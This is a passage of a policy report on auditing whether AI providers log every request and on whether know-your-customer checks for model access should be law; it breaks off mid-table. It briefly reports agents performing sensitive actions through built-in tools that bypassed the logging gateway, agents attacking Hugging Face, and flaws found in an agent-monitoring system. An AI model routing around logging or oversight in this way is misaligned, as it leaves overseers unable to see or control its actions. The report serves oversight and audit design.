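These techniques can show that a record hasn't changed, or that a named model produced a given answer. None of them can show that the provider recorded every request, because they only protect or test what the provider has already supplied.

The log that omitted the software firm's two requests could still pass these checks. If the gateway had put its eight entries into a hash tree that evening and sent the regulator the root, every later proof would pass. If the provider ran attested gateway software on 100 machines, it could answer the two requests on another machine, and the 100 attestations would still be genuine. A checker that reruns a random sample of answers can choose only from those the provider has disclosed. A receipt can expose a missing entry, but only if the provider issued one and somebody is willing to produce it. The software firm would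 have good reason to throw its receipts away.

Kodathala saw something similar happen without any dishonesty. In tests with two agent systems, the agents could use the gateway but also kept their built-in tools for files, websites and commands. The model carried out the sensitive action with those tools and never contacted the gateway, so the hash chain had no decision to record.

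## Finding out what was never recorded

To find the two requests missing from the provider's log in the earlier example, an auditor needs evidence the provider doesn't control, such as the auditor's own requests, a customer's log, a bank statement or a cloud company's bill for the machines.

### Planted requests

An auditor can create its own evidence by sending requests through ordinary accounts, noting the time, model and token count of each, and later checking that they all appear in the provider's log. If the provider omits a share *p* of entries at random and the auditor secretly sends *n* requests, the chance of catching at least one omission is

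1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the provider omits 1% of entries, an auditor who sends 300 requests has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the records. The same chance takes about 3,000 requests if the provider omits one entry in 1,000, and about 30,000 if it omits one in 10,000. A program can send that many short requests cheaply.

The auditor must receive the whole log, or a hash-tree root that commits the provider to its contents, before revealing which requests were its own. Otherwise the provider could add any missing entries for those requests before handing over the log.

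Planted requests also make it harder for a provider to blame missing entries on a known fault. If the auditor's tests confirm that the logging system loses one entry in 10,000, and the losses are independent, the chance that it lost both of the software firm's requests is one in 100 million. A server failure could have lost both at once, but it should also have lost other customers' requests from the same minutes.

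The same method can test the access rule. The software firm, which has no approval for security work, could request the restricted model on the auditor's behalf. If the firm gets a response from the model, the auditor has found a fault in the gateway and can check whether the provider recorded the request under the right account.

An auditor will have trouble opening a secret account with a provider that checks identities, because a good check should reject a false name. The auditor could instead recruit existing customers to send a few test requests each. Their requests would also look more natural than those from a new account that only sends tests.

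However, the formula assumes that every request is equally likely to go missing. Suppose the provider instead omits everything that one favoured customer does, and that customer generates 1% of all traffic. The log is missing 1% of its entries, as before, but none of the auditor's 300 requests came from that customer, so all of them appear in the log. The same would be true if the auditor sent 300,000. Planted requests are therefore a good test for careless record keeping but a poor one for a secret deal to keep a customer's activity out of the log.

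### What a customer can record

Some large customers already keep a second record of their requests. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that PayPal's staff and software use to reach AI models. As of September 2026, it served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

For each request, PayPal's gateway records the time, the user or application, the model, the vendor, the token counts, the cost and the outcome. When an employee makes a request, the record identifies that employee, but the vendor may know them only as a user of PayPal's account.

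The gateway records the number and timing of requests itself, but it copies the token counts from the vendor's response. If a vendor inflates a count, the same false number appears in both logs, so comparing them can reveal a missing request but not an inflated count. PayPal calculates the cost from its own price list, so it could at least notice if a vendor charged the wrong price.

An auditor would also have to match the entries in the two logs. PayPal's gateway creates its own identifier for each request, and the published list of fields doesn't include the vendor's identifier. Unless the two companies agreed on a shared identifier, the auditor would have to match entries by time, model and token count. Sasidharan and colleagues don't report any comparison with vendors' logs or invoices, so it is unclear how closely the records would match.

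A customer's log can be incomplete too, so when it disagrees with the provider's log, either one may be wrong. An earlier version of PayPal's logging system silently lost records when its queue filled up, when it ran out of retries, when a server shut down or when a caller disconnected early. PayPal moved logging to the proxy, the program that every request passes through, and ran both systems in parallel for a while to compare them. A proxy crash can now lose only a few seconds of entries.

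Comparing the two logs can also reveal a stolen key. PayPal's developers never hold a vendor's key, because PayPal's gateway adds it to each request. If the vendor's log contains requests that the gateway never sent, a thief may have the key, or an employee may have found a way around the gateway. The victim of the three-week theft described earlier could have looked for the same mismatch if it had kept a complete log of its own requests.

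### Payments and cloud records

Bank statements provide another check, because neither the provider nor the customer writes them. An auditor can multiply the usage in the provider's log by the price and compare the result with the money received. Extra money may mean the log is missing paid requests, although prepayments and discounts can also cause a difference. This check can't detect missing requests made with free credits or under a flat subscription, because they produce no separate payment.

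If customers buy a model through Amazon or Google, the cloud company bills them and has its own usage data, so the auditor can compare the model provider's log with the cloud company's invoices.

If a provider rents its machines, the cloud company has records of it as a customer. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies record what hardware each customer rents and for how many hours, and that customers can hardly falsify these records. Cloud companies also monitor power use and network traffic to keep the machines running, and some measure how busy each chip is. They can't ordinarily inspect a customer's code or data. A cloud company may therefore know that a provider's machines were busy on a certain night, but not which model was running or whose requests it was answering.

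Multiplying the hours rented by the hardware's top speed gives an upper limit on how much computation the provider could have done. Readings from the chips, their memory and their power supply allow a closer estimate. Power use is only a rough guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Software can also use such readings to guess what kind of work a machine is doing. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly generated the test data themselves under fairly uniform conditions. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the result could get a company reported to a regulator. A company could also disguise its workload, although this would probably slow the work down.

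### A worked example

Suppose a provider's log for October contains 465 billion output tokens from a restricted model. It charges $20 per million output tokens and, for simplicity, nothing for input, so it should have received $9.3 million. Its bank statements show $9.3 million. The customers that run their own gateways report totals within 0.1% of the provider's.

The auditor then checks the cloud company's invoice. It lists 1,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, rented to the provider for all 744 hours of October. In a test, one accelerator produced a million output tokens an hour.

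| Item | Evidence | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Total rented | Cloud company's invoice | 744,000 |
| Customer requests | Provider's usage log, converted at the test speed | 465,000 |
| Idle time | Cloud company's power readings | 150,000 |
| Internal testing | Provider's engineering records | 90,000 |
| Restarts and failed jobs | Provider's engineering records | 14,000 |
| Unexplained | Total minus the four items above | 25,000 |

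In 25,000 accelerator-hours, the model could produce 25 billion tokens, enough for about eight million summaries of the same length as the software firm's. Nothing in the payments or the customers' logs indicated this.

The gap may still have an innocent explanation, because its size depends heavily on the rate used to convert tokens to hours. If the accelerators averaged 950,000 tokens an hour, the customers' requests took about 489,000 hours and the gap shrinks to about 500 hours. If they averaged 1,050,000, the gap grows to about 47,000 hours. The auditor can't report a violation on this evidence, but it has good reason to measure the speed again on the provider's real workload.

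The auditor should also be suspicious of the rows with no gap. The only evidence for 104,000 hours of testing, restarts and failed jobs is the provider's own engineering records. If the provider had served a secret customer and recorded the work as internal testing, the hours would still have added up. The cloud company meters the data entering and leaving its machines, so the auditor could check whether the machines supposedly running tests were exchanging data with an outside address. Such traffic wouldn't prove there was a secret customer, since some tests let the model use the internet.

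### If the customer helps to hide the use

An unapproved customer may help the provider to hide its requests, which weakens some kinds of evidence more than others.

| Evidence | If the provider acts alone | If the customer cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Planted requests | Can reveal omissions spread across many customers | Reveal nothing, because the auditor doesn't send requests through the secret customer's account |
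| Customer's own log | Contains the missing requests | The customer can delete or withhold it |
| Payments | Can reveal money with no matching usage | The customer can pay for "consulting", or in shares or services |
| Cloud bills for hardware | Can reveal machine time with no matching usage | Still show the machine time, but the provider can call it testing |

The cloud company's evidence is the most robust of the four because the model has to run on some machine, however little the customer discloses. It is also the least precise. The auditor can check a customer's log request by request, but the machine records in the worked example leave millions of possible requests in doubt.

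If the provider runs its own data centre, it also controls the hardware records. An auditor would then need evidence from a source outside the provider's control, such as the electricity company's meter, which would show even less about what the machines were doing.

### The precedent in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check records kept by the people they inspect. The operator of a civilian nuclear plant logs how much uranium or plutonium arrives, leaves and remains on site, and its government reports the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors then count and weigh containers, take samples for analysis and measure radiation with their own instruments.

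They compare the material that should be at the plant with the material they can find. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the plant measures 517 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Some plutonium may be stuck in pipes, and every measurement has an error, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone stole any. Inspectors therefore ask whether the difference is larger than those errors could explain.

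In a large plant, measurement errors can exceed the amount of plutonium from which someone might make a bomb, which the IAEA puts at about 8 kg. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times that amount. The IAEA therefore also uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between inspections.

The 25,000 unexplained hours in the worked example are a kind of "material unaccounted for" (MUF), but computing use is harder to account for than plutonium. Plutonium remains in the plant, so inspectors who doubt a measurement can weigh it again. An auditor who arrives in November can't measure the work the accelerators did in October if nobody measured it at the time.

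The conversion from hours to tokens also varies with the length of the prompts, the number of requests a machine handles at once and the software it runs. If an engineer makes the model 10% faster in the middle of the month, the conversion changes. Unlike the operator of a nuclear plant, who can't copy plutonium, a provider can also copy a model to machines the auditor doesn't know about.

The unrecorded use that matters can also be tiny. If the software firm's two unrecorded requests were as long as its contract summary, one accelerator would process them in about 22 seconds. No audit of computing capacity could find them, because the uncertainty about the machines' speed alone amounts to more than 20,000 hours in either direction.

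Even a large distillation campaign might be hard to find this way. Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running one with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. If each answer had 1,000 output tokens, the campaign would need 28,800 accelerator-hours in the example, only slightly more than October's unexplained gap. Capacity checks are therefore most useful for finding very heavy use, or a whole group of machines that the provider didn't declare.

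### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

Whoever plants the requests and compares the records may have a reason to find nothing wrong. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. The low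 price suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
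- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their results matched those of the engineers.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

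Many false results fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories where they had been assigned at random, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest people.

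The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because the owners expected the regulator to receive accurate results. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study, so the owners had reason to fear it. Better audits might have changed much less if the regulator had not acted on the results.

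The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each supports the others. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

One obstacle to carrying them over to AI is that a second auditor can't watch last week's model requests happen again, whereas a factory is usually still polluting when the repeat measurement is taken, typically ten days after the first auditor's visit. The second auditor could plant new requests, ask a different sample of customers for their logs, or recalculate the machine hours. These checks would expose an auditor who had skipped the work, but they would be weaker than measuring the same chimney twice.

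### Evaluators inside AI companies

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. These "embedded evaluators" could watch a model's training, talk to staff and examine how the company runs its models. OpenAI promised to do something similar, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

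The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat results support that argument, since the factories there also chose and paid their auditors. Anthropic said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

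On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given broader access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction, but without revealing the redacted material.

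METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at this level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

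Reports differ on whether METR can see customer data. NDTV says METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data only as something that Anthropic may redact from what METR publishes, and UA.News gives a similar account. If Anthropic only redacts customer data, METR could compare the usage log with the verification files and publish the number of mismatches, but it may be unable to make that comparison if it cannot see the data.

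Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators keeping permanent inspectors in the largest banks, though Anthropic, not a regulator, chose METR, and it agreed to the arrangement voluntarily. NDTV cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

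Outsiders have also gained some access at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, documented the July break-in in which OpenAI's agents targeted the AI company Hugging Face. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

In a separate pilot, Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use Claude. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* says each group designed a study using about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received aggregate findings with privacy protections. Researchers can learn a lot about common uses from such findings, but they can't discover a conversation that Anthropic left out of the data.

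None of these accounts describes an evaluator checking whether a usage log is complete. An evaluator with METR's access could ask for a list of every machine that holds a copy of Claude Mythos, then ask engineers how staff and programs can reach each one without going through the customer gateway. The evaluator could then send a test request by each route and see which log, if any, records it. This doesn't require any customer's name, so Anthropic could allow it even if it keeps customer data off limits.

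## Should identity checks be required by law?

Most of the identity checks described earlier are voluntary, as is Anthropic's agreement to let METR examine its systems. A company that finds the checks expensive can relax them. As of December 2026, US law appears to impose no general duty to verify customers before selling them access to an AI model, apart from the June order to Anthropic, which lasted 18 days. The government has gone further with cloud companies, which rent out the machines that models run on.

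### Duties on cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to make their foreign resellers do the same (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The proposal was a response to attackers who rented American servers, used them for a break-in and quickly moved to new ones, sometimes through resellers that might not have known who they were. Cloud companies would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

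Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists what a cloud company would have collected under the proposed rule: names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The company would also have had to look into foreign owners who held at least 25% of a customer or substantially controlled it. Like a bank, it would have needed a reasonable belief about each customer's true identity. If it couldn't form one, it would have had to take steps such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it. Since a cloud company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, it would have had to collect some information from everyone.

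Commerce appears never to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI policies, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no final version. Donald Trump's executive order of January 2021 was the basis for the proposed identity checks, and Joe Biden's of October 2023 added the reports on AI training and the duties concerning resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but a March 2026 notice on govinfo still lists the 2021 order among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency. Commerce could therefore revive the identity checks more easily than the reporting and reseller requirements.

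In November 2026 the bureau (BIS) took a narrower approach with the rule on remote access to chips mentioned earlier. A data centre needs a licence to give companies tied to China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators already above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

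The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for knowing something about their customers' customers. According to the National Law Review, if the operator of a foreign data centre can't or won't say who rents its machines, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

BIS may have to defend the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. BIS now says that renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

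### Duties on companies that sell model access

The software firm with the contract tool sends text to a model and gets text back, without renting a machine. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* says the 2024 proposal covered computing resources on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined". An API customer normally doesn't choose the software, so an ordinary account would probably have fallen outside the rule. A service that also runs the customer's own code might have been covered.

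The November rule may affect model sellers indirectly. Jones Day says the rule also requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models for the restricted companies. An overseas data centre that hosts a model might therefore have to ask the model's seller who its customers are and who owns them.

The AI bills before Congress mostly concern what developers do with their models. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).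 Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, but they had published no text as of September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would require safety plans, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft borrows language from recent California laws and would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

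None of these descriptions mentions a duty to identify customers. Providers might have to report a customer's misuse, such as using a model to break into a hospital, if it counted as an incident, but that depends on definitions Congress hasn't settled. Mandatory audits could also support identity checks indirectly, but only if the provider had already promised to do them. For example, if a provider's safety plan says that only verified customers can use a restricted model, an auditor can test whether the provider kept that promise.

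The bills may change a good deal. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with Trump still president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without its Republican co-author.

The EU's AI Act requires logs rather than identity checks. Under Articles 12 and 19, a high-risk AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must record events automatically, and its provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. The logs must name whoever verified a match for certain systems that identify people remotely by their face or other biometric data, but the Act doesn't require a named person in the logs of other systems. In July 2026, the EU postponed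 these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A tool that summarises contracts for law offices would probably not count as high-risk, so the duties would not apply to it.

### The case for a mandate

Egan and Heim proposed KYC for cloud companies in 2023. At the time, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could rent time on one, and American cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim saw cloud access as easier to control than chips because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export.

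Egan and Heim expected the scheme to be cheap because it would apply only above a threshold of computing power. They suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million and which only a handful of models had reached. Customers who spend that much usually negotiate with a sales team, so the cloud company already knows something about them. The company also counts chip-hours for billing, so it can notice a large training project without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, but they expected few borderline cases because most customers use far less computing power than a frontier developer.

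Above the threshold, a cloud company would record the customer's directors, board members and owners, check them against government registers and ask what the computing power was for. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government, for example because their funding was unclear.

When identity checks are voluntary, a strict company can lose customers to a lax one. Anthropic risked this when it required customers of its best models to let it keep their data, and OpenAI then offered similar customers zero retention. If both companies had the same legal duty, neither could win business by dropping it. Egan and Heim also suggest that legislation could protect competing providers' sharing of information about suspicious customers, which they warn antitrust law may restrict.

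They also propose spot checks, penalties large enough to deter violations, and rewards for employees who report them. The rewards could be especially useful against false records. In the earlier example, a provider had reason to be honest only if the chance of discovery exceeded 19%. A report from an engineer who had seen somebody edit the log could raise that chance more than most outside tests could.

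### From large contracts to small requests

Egan and Heim's proposed threshold works because dangerous training runs use a lot of compute. Their proposal didn't cover requests to finished models, which can be dangerous even when they use very little compute.

Even the campaign of 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba would have stayed well below any threshold meant for frontier developers. At 1,000 output tokens per exchange and $20 per million tokens, the figures used in earlier examples, the whole campaign would have cost $576,000. That is about $23 for each of its roughly 25,000 accounts, too little for a sales team to negotiate with any of them. At the speed assumed in the capacity audit, the campaign would have needed only about 27 accelerators running for 45 days, compared with the roughly 750 chips in the November rule.

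A law on model access would therefore have to cover nearly every account or select accounts by something other than size. Egan and Heim considered a similar choice for training. They acknowledged that some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but rejected a threshold low enough to cover every model because it would produce too much information to be useful and burden too many companies. The same objection applies to checking the passports of millions of API customers.

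Customer checks are harder to reconcile with privacy for AI models than for cloud computing. Chip-hours reveal little about a customer's work, but a model provider often has to read a prompt to know whether a request was harmful. However, a model provider can compare a customer's stated purpose with its requests, while a cloud company can do little to verify what a customer says it wants the machines for.

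Egan and Heim also hoped that a federal requirement for companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it easier to tell who owned a shell company. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so a model provider that wanted to know who owned an American customer would have to find out for itself.

### The Cato Institute's objections

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, divided the argument for KYC into eight assumptions. It accepted the first, that Americans may generally do business without the government dictating what records they keep, and disputed the other seven. Its test case was an AI company required to track customers who do cybersecurity work. The company would ask each customer how many accounts it wanted, what share of them would be used for cybersecurity work and what that work was. It would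 also keep its logs for at least 30 days.

Cato doubts that a law could define the risky work. Testing a network, studying flaws and installing routine patches could all count as "cyber-related activity". A nervous regulator would probably include too much, and start-ups might avoid security work to escape the scrutiny.

A law could avoid much of this by tying the duty to a capability instead of an industry. Under the access rule described earlier, the software firm never had to declare anything, because it needed approval only to ask the restricted model to find or exploit flaws. But someone still has to define which requests count so that classifiers can recognise them, and the classifiers sometimes block harmless work.

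The case for a legal requirement also assumes that the alternatives to KYC are inadequate. Cato would first try higher criminal penalties, more funding for investigators and support for stronger cybersecurity. That order is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, where society can learn from each case, but less convincing for biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic. Higher penalties also deter only people who expect the police to identify them, and linking usage records to real names makes identification more likely.

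Skilled attackers may get around the check. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, pointed out that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time. ITIF feared that companies would move money and staff from finding such attackers to collecting identity documents. Checking identity when an account opens does not stop someone from taking it over later, which is a good reason not to let identity checks replace monitoring.

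Cato's example of two users with the same prompt is a weaker argument against KYC than it first appears. One user is testing a rural hospital system's defences with permission, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. Both ask the model to map the network's exposed services. Cato says nobody could distinguish them without knowing more about the users, but that is also the main reason to collect such information. Cato replies that honest customers would tell the truth and criminals would lie, so KYC would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". This objection is strong against a questionnaire but weaker if the provider phones the hospital to confirm the contract, although no provider could do this for millions of accounts.

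### A detector that is 99% accurate

Cato also doubts that a provider could tell innocent activity from activity worth investigating. This would be hard even with a very good detector. If 1,000 of 10 million accounts belonged to abusers, a detector that caught 99% of those accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 990 abusive accounts and 99,990 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
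|---|---|---|
| 1,000 abusers | 990 | 10 |
| 9,999,000 other customers | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

Only about one flagged account in 102 belongs to an abuser. For that share to reach half, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent customer in 10,000, instead of one in 100. The number of abusers is an assumption, and if there were 100,000, half of the flags would be right.

The harm depends on what happens after an account is flagged. If the provider closes every flagged account, nearly 100,000 innocent customers lose access. If it must report every flag to the government, investigators have to find the 990 names that matter among 100,980. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each flag, the provider needs about 14 full-time staff for a year, which a large company can afford. It needs about 170 if the detector produces as many new flags every month.

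A second test would help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 980 abusers and 1,000 innocent customers would be flagged by both tests. In practice, if one classifier flags a security researcher's prompts, another often will too, so the number of innocent customers would be higher.

A badly written law could make the problem worse. Cato expects companies to flag every borderline case if they face penalties for missing a risky customer. Legislators could reduce that pressure by punishing companies for poor procedures rather than for each abuser they miss. The "reasonable belief" standard for banks already leaves room for honest mistakes.

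### Privacy and speech

The records could help attackers. Cato warns that descriptions of customers' security work might include product plans or unpatched flaws in their clients' systems, and that storing thousands of them together would give a thief a list of targets. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, warned that the cloud proposal could create targets for malicious actors and asked Commerce to change it to protect privacy.

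A legislature could limit the damage by requiring providers to collect and keep less information. A provider needs a hospital's agreement to confirm that it authorised a test, but not a list of the hospital's weaknesses. The provider could also store the result of the check separately from the prompts and delete the supporting papers sooner. Cato fears that regulators would push for longer retention, perhaps the five years that the Bank Secrecy Act requires of banks. A fixed retention limit in the statute would protect against this better than a promise from the regulator.

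People may also stop asking legitimate questions. Security researchers, academics and journalists often ask models how attacks work, and Cato expects many to stop, or to switch models, if the government might review their questions. The US Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) and struck down a law that made people request delivery of communist propaganda from abroad in writing. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

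These cases don't settle whether a government could require ID to use a chatbot. An ID requirement that covered every question, including those about politics or medicine, would resemble the law in *Lamont* more closely than one limited to requests for software exploits. Providers could require an identity check only for working attack code and let people ask general questions about how attacks work without one.

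### Enforcement, small companies and open-weight models

Cato's last two assumptions are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Many attackers live in places where American subpoenas have little effect, and the agencies likely to pursue them are short of money and staff. Cato expects those agencies to avoid hard cases and concentrate on start-ups. These are serious problems for prosecution, but a provider can close an account without an arrest, and a verified identity makes it harder for the same person to open another.

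Cato notes that the bank-reporting statute lets the Treasury designate an institution as an "agent of the United States Government", and warns that a broad KYC law could give AI companies a similar role. This could make prosecutions harder too, because the constitutional limits on government searches also apply to companies that search on the government's behalf.

Mandatory checks would cost small sellers a larger share of their revenue. A compliance programme costing $1 million a year would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $5 million. Anthropic's framework for its draft bill would exempt any developer that doesn't train very large models. It would also exempt those with annual AI revenue of $500 million or less unless their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Using the same cut-off for KYC would exempt start-ups,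 but also the small resellers that are most likely to hide their clients. If the duty instead applied to anyone who sold access to a particular dangerous model, a small company could avoid the cost by not selling that model.

Customers can avoid a gateway entirely by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own hardware. Banks had a related problem called structuring, in which customers split large cash deposits into amounts just below the reporting limit. Cato argues that spreading work across accounts, providers and open-weight models is cheaper than structuring and much harder to detect.

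How much this matters depends on the task. If an open-weight model can write a convincing phishing email, requiring a passport to get one from Claude mainly inconveniences honest people. But a criminal who switches to an open-weight model loses a valuable ability if only a restricted model can find a certain kind of flaw. Defenders switch too. The company that used a Chinese model to investigate its break-in did so because of strict refusals, and an advance identity check might have prevented the switch.

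### What KYC has achieved in banking

Cato cites a single year in which the American bank-reporting system cost $59 billion, produced 28 million reports and led to 275 investigations by the IRS, the federal tax agency, or about 102,000 reports and $215 million per investigation. Egan and Heim quote a lower estimate for American financial institutions, whose compliance costs they put at $40.7 billion in 2022, and a worldwide estimate of $274.1 billion.

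However, the 275 investigations are a poor measure of the benefits. They cover only one agency, although others also use bank reports, and they leave out any criminals who avoided banks because of the checks, whom nobody can count directly. The comparison shows that reports rarely lead to an IRS investigation, but we can't tell from it how much money laundering there would be without KYC.

There is better evidence that penalties change how banks behave, as the rise in reports after the Bank of Boston's penalty suggests. Egan and Heim add that customers became more evasive. The checks therefore changed how banks and customers behaved, but this does not prove that the checks reduced crime.

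Congress has repeatedly complained about the volume of cash transaction reports. According to Cato, Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to cut them by at least 30%, and found in 2001 that they were again interfering with law enforcement. In 2020 it ordered another review of the $10,000 threshold. Part of the problem is that the threshold has not kept up with inflation. Prices have risen more than sevenfold since 1972, so banks now report many transactions that would once have been far too small to report. A fixed threshold in an AI law could become outdated much faster, which is why Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise theirs regularly.

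These figures are a stronger argument against mass reporting than against identity checks. A bank must report a cash deposit above $10,000 even if it has known the customer for decades and suspects nothing. A law could instead require an AI company to verify its customers' identities, keep the results, and report only serious misuse that a reviewer had confirmed. That would still cost money and create a store of personal data, but it wouldn't send the government millions of reports about ordinary customers.

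### A duty limited to dangerous capabilities

Cato and the supporters of KYC come close to agreeing on checks for a small group of customers. Cato calls KYC potentially "compelling" when an AI company gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Egan and Heim wanted detailed checks only for the few customers with the most computing power, perhaps with a lighter check for everyone else.

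Suppose a law applied only to a restricted model with 10,000 applicants, and 1% of them were abusers.

| | Every API account | Restricted model only |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts to check | 10 million | 10,000 |
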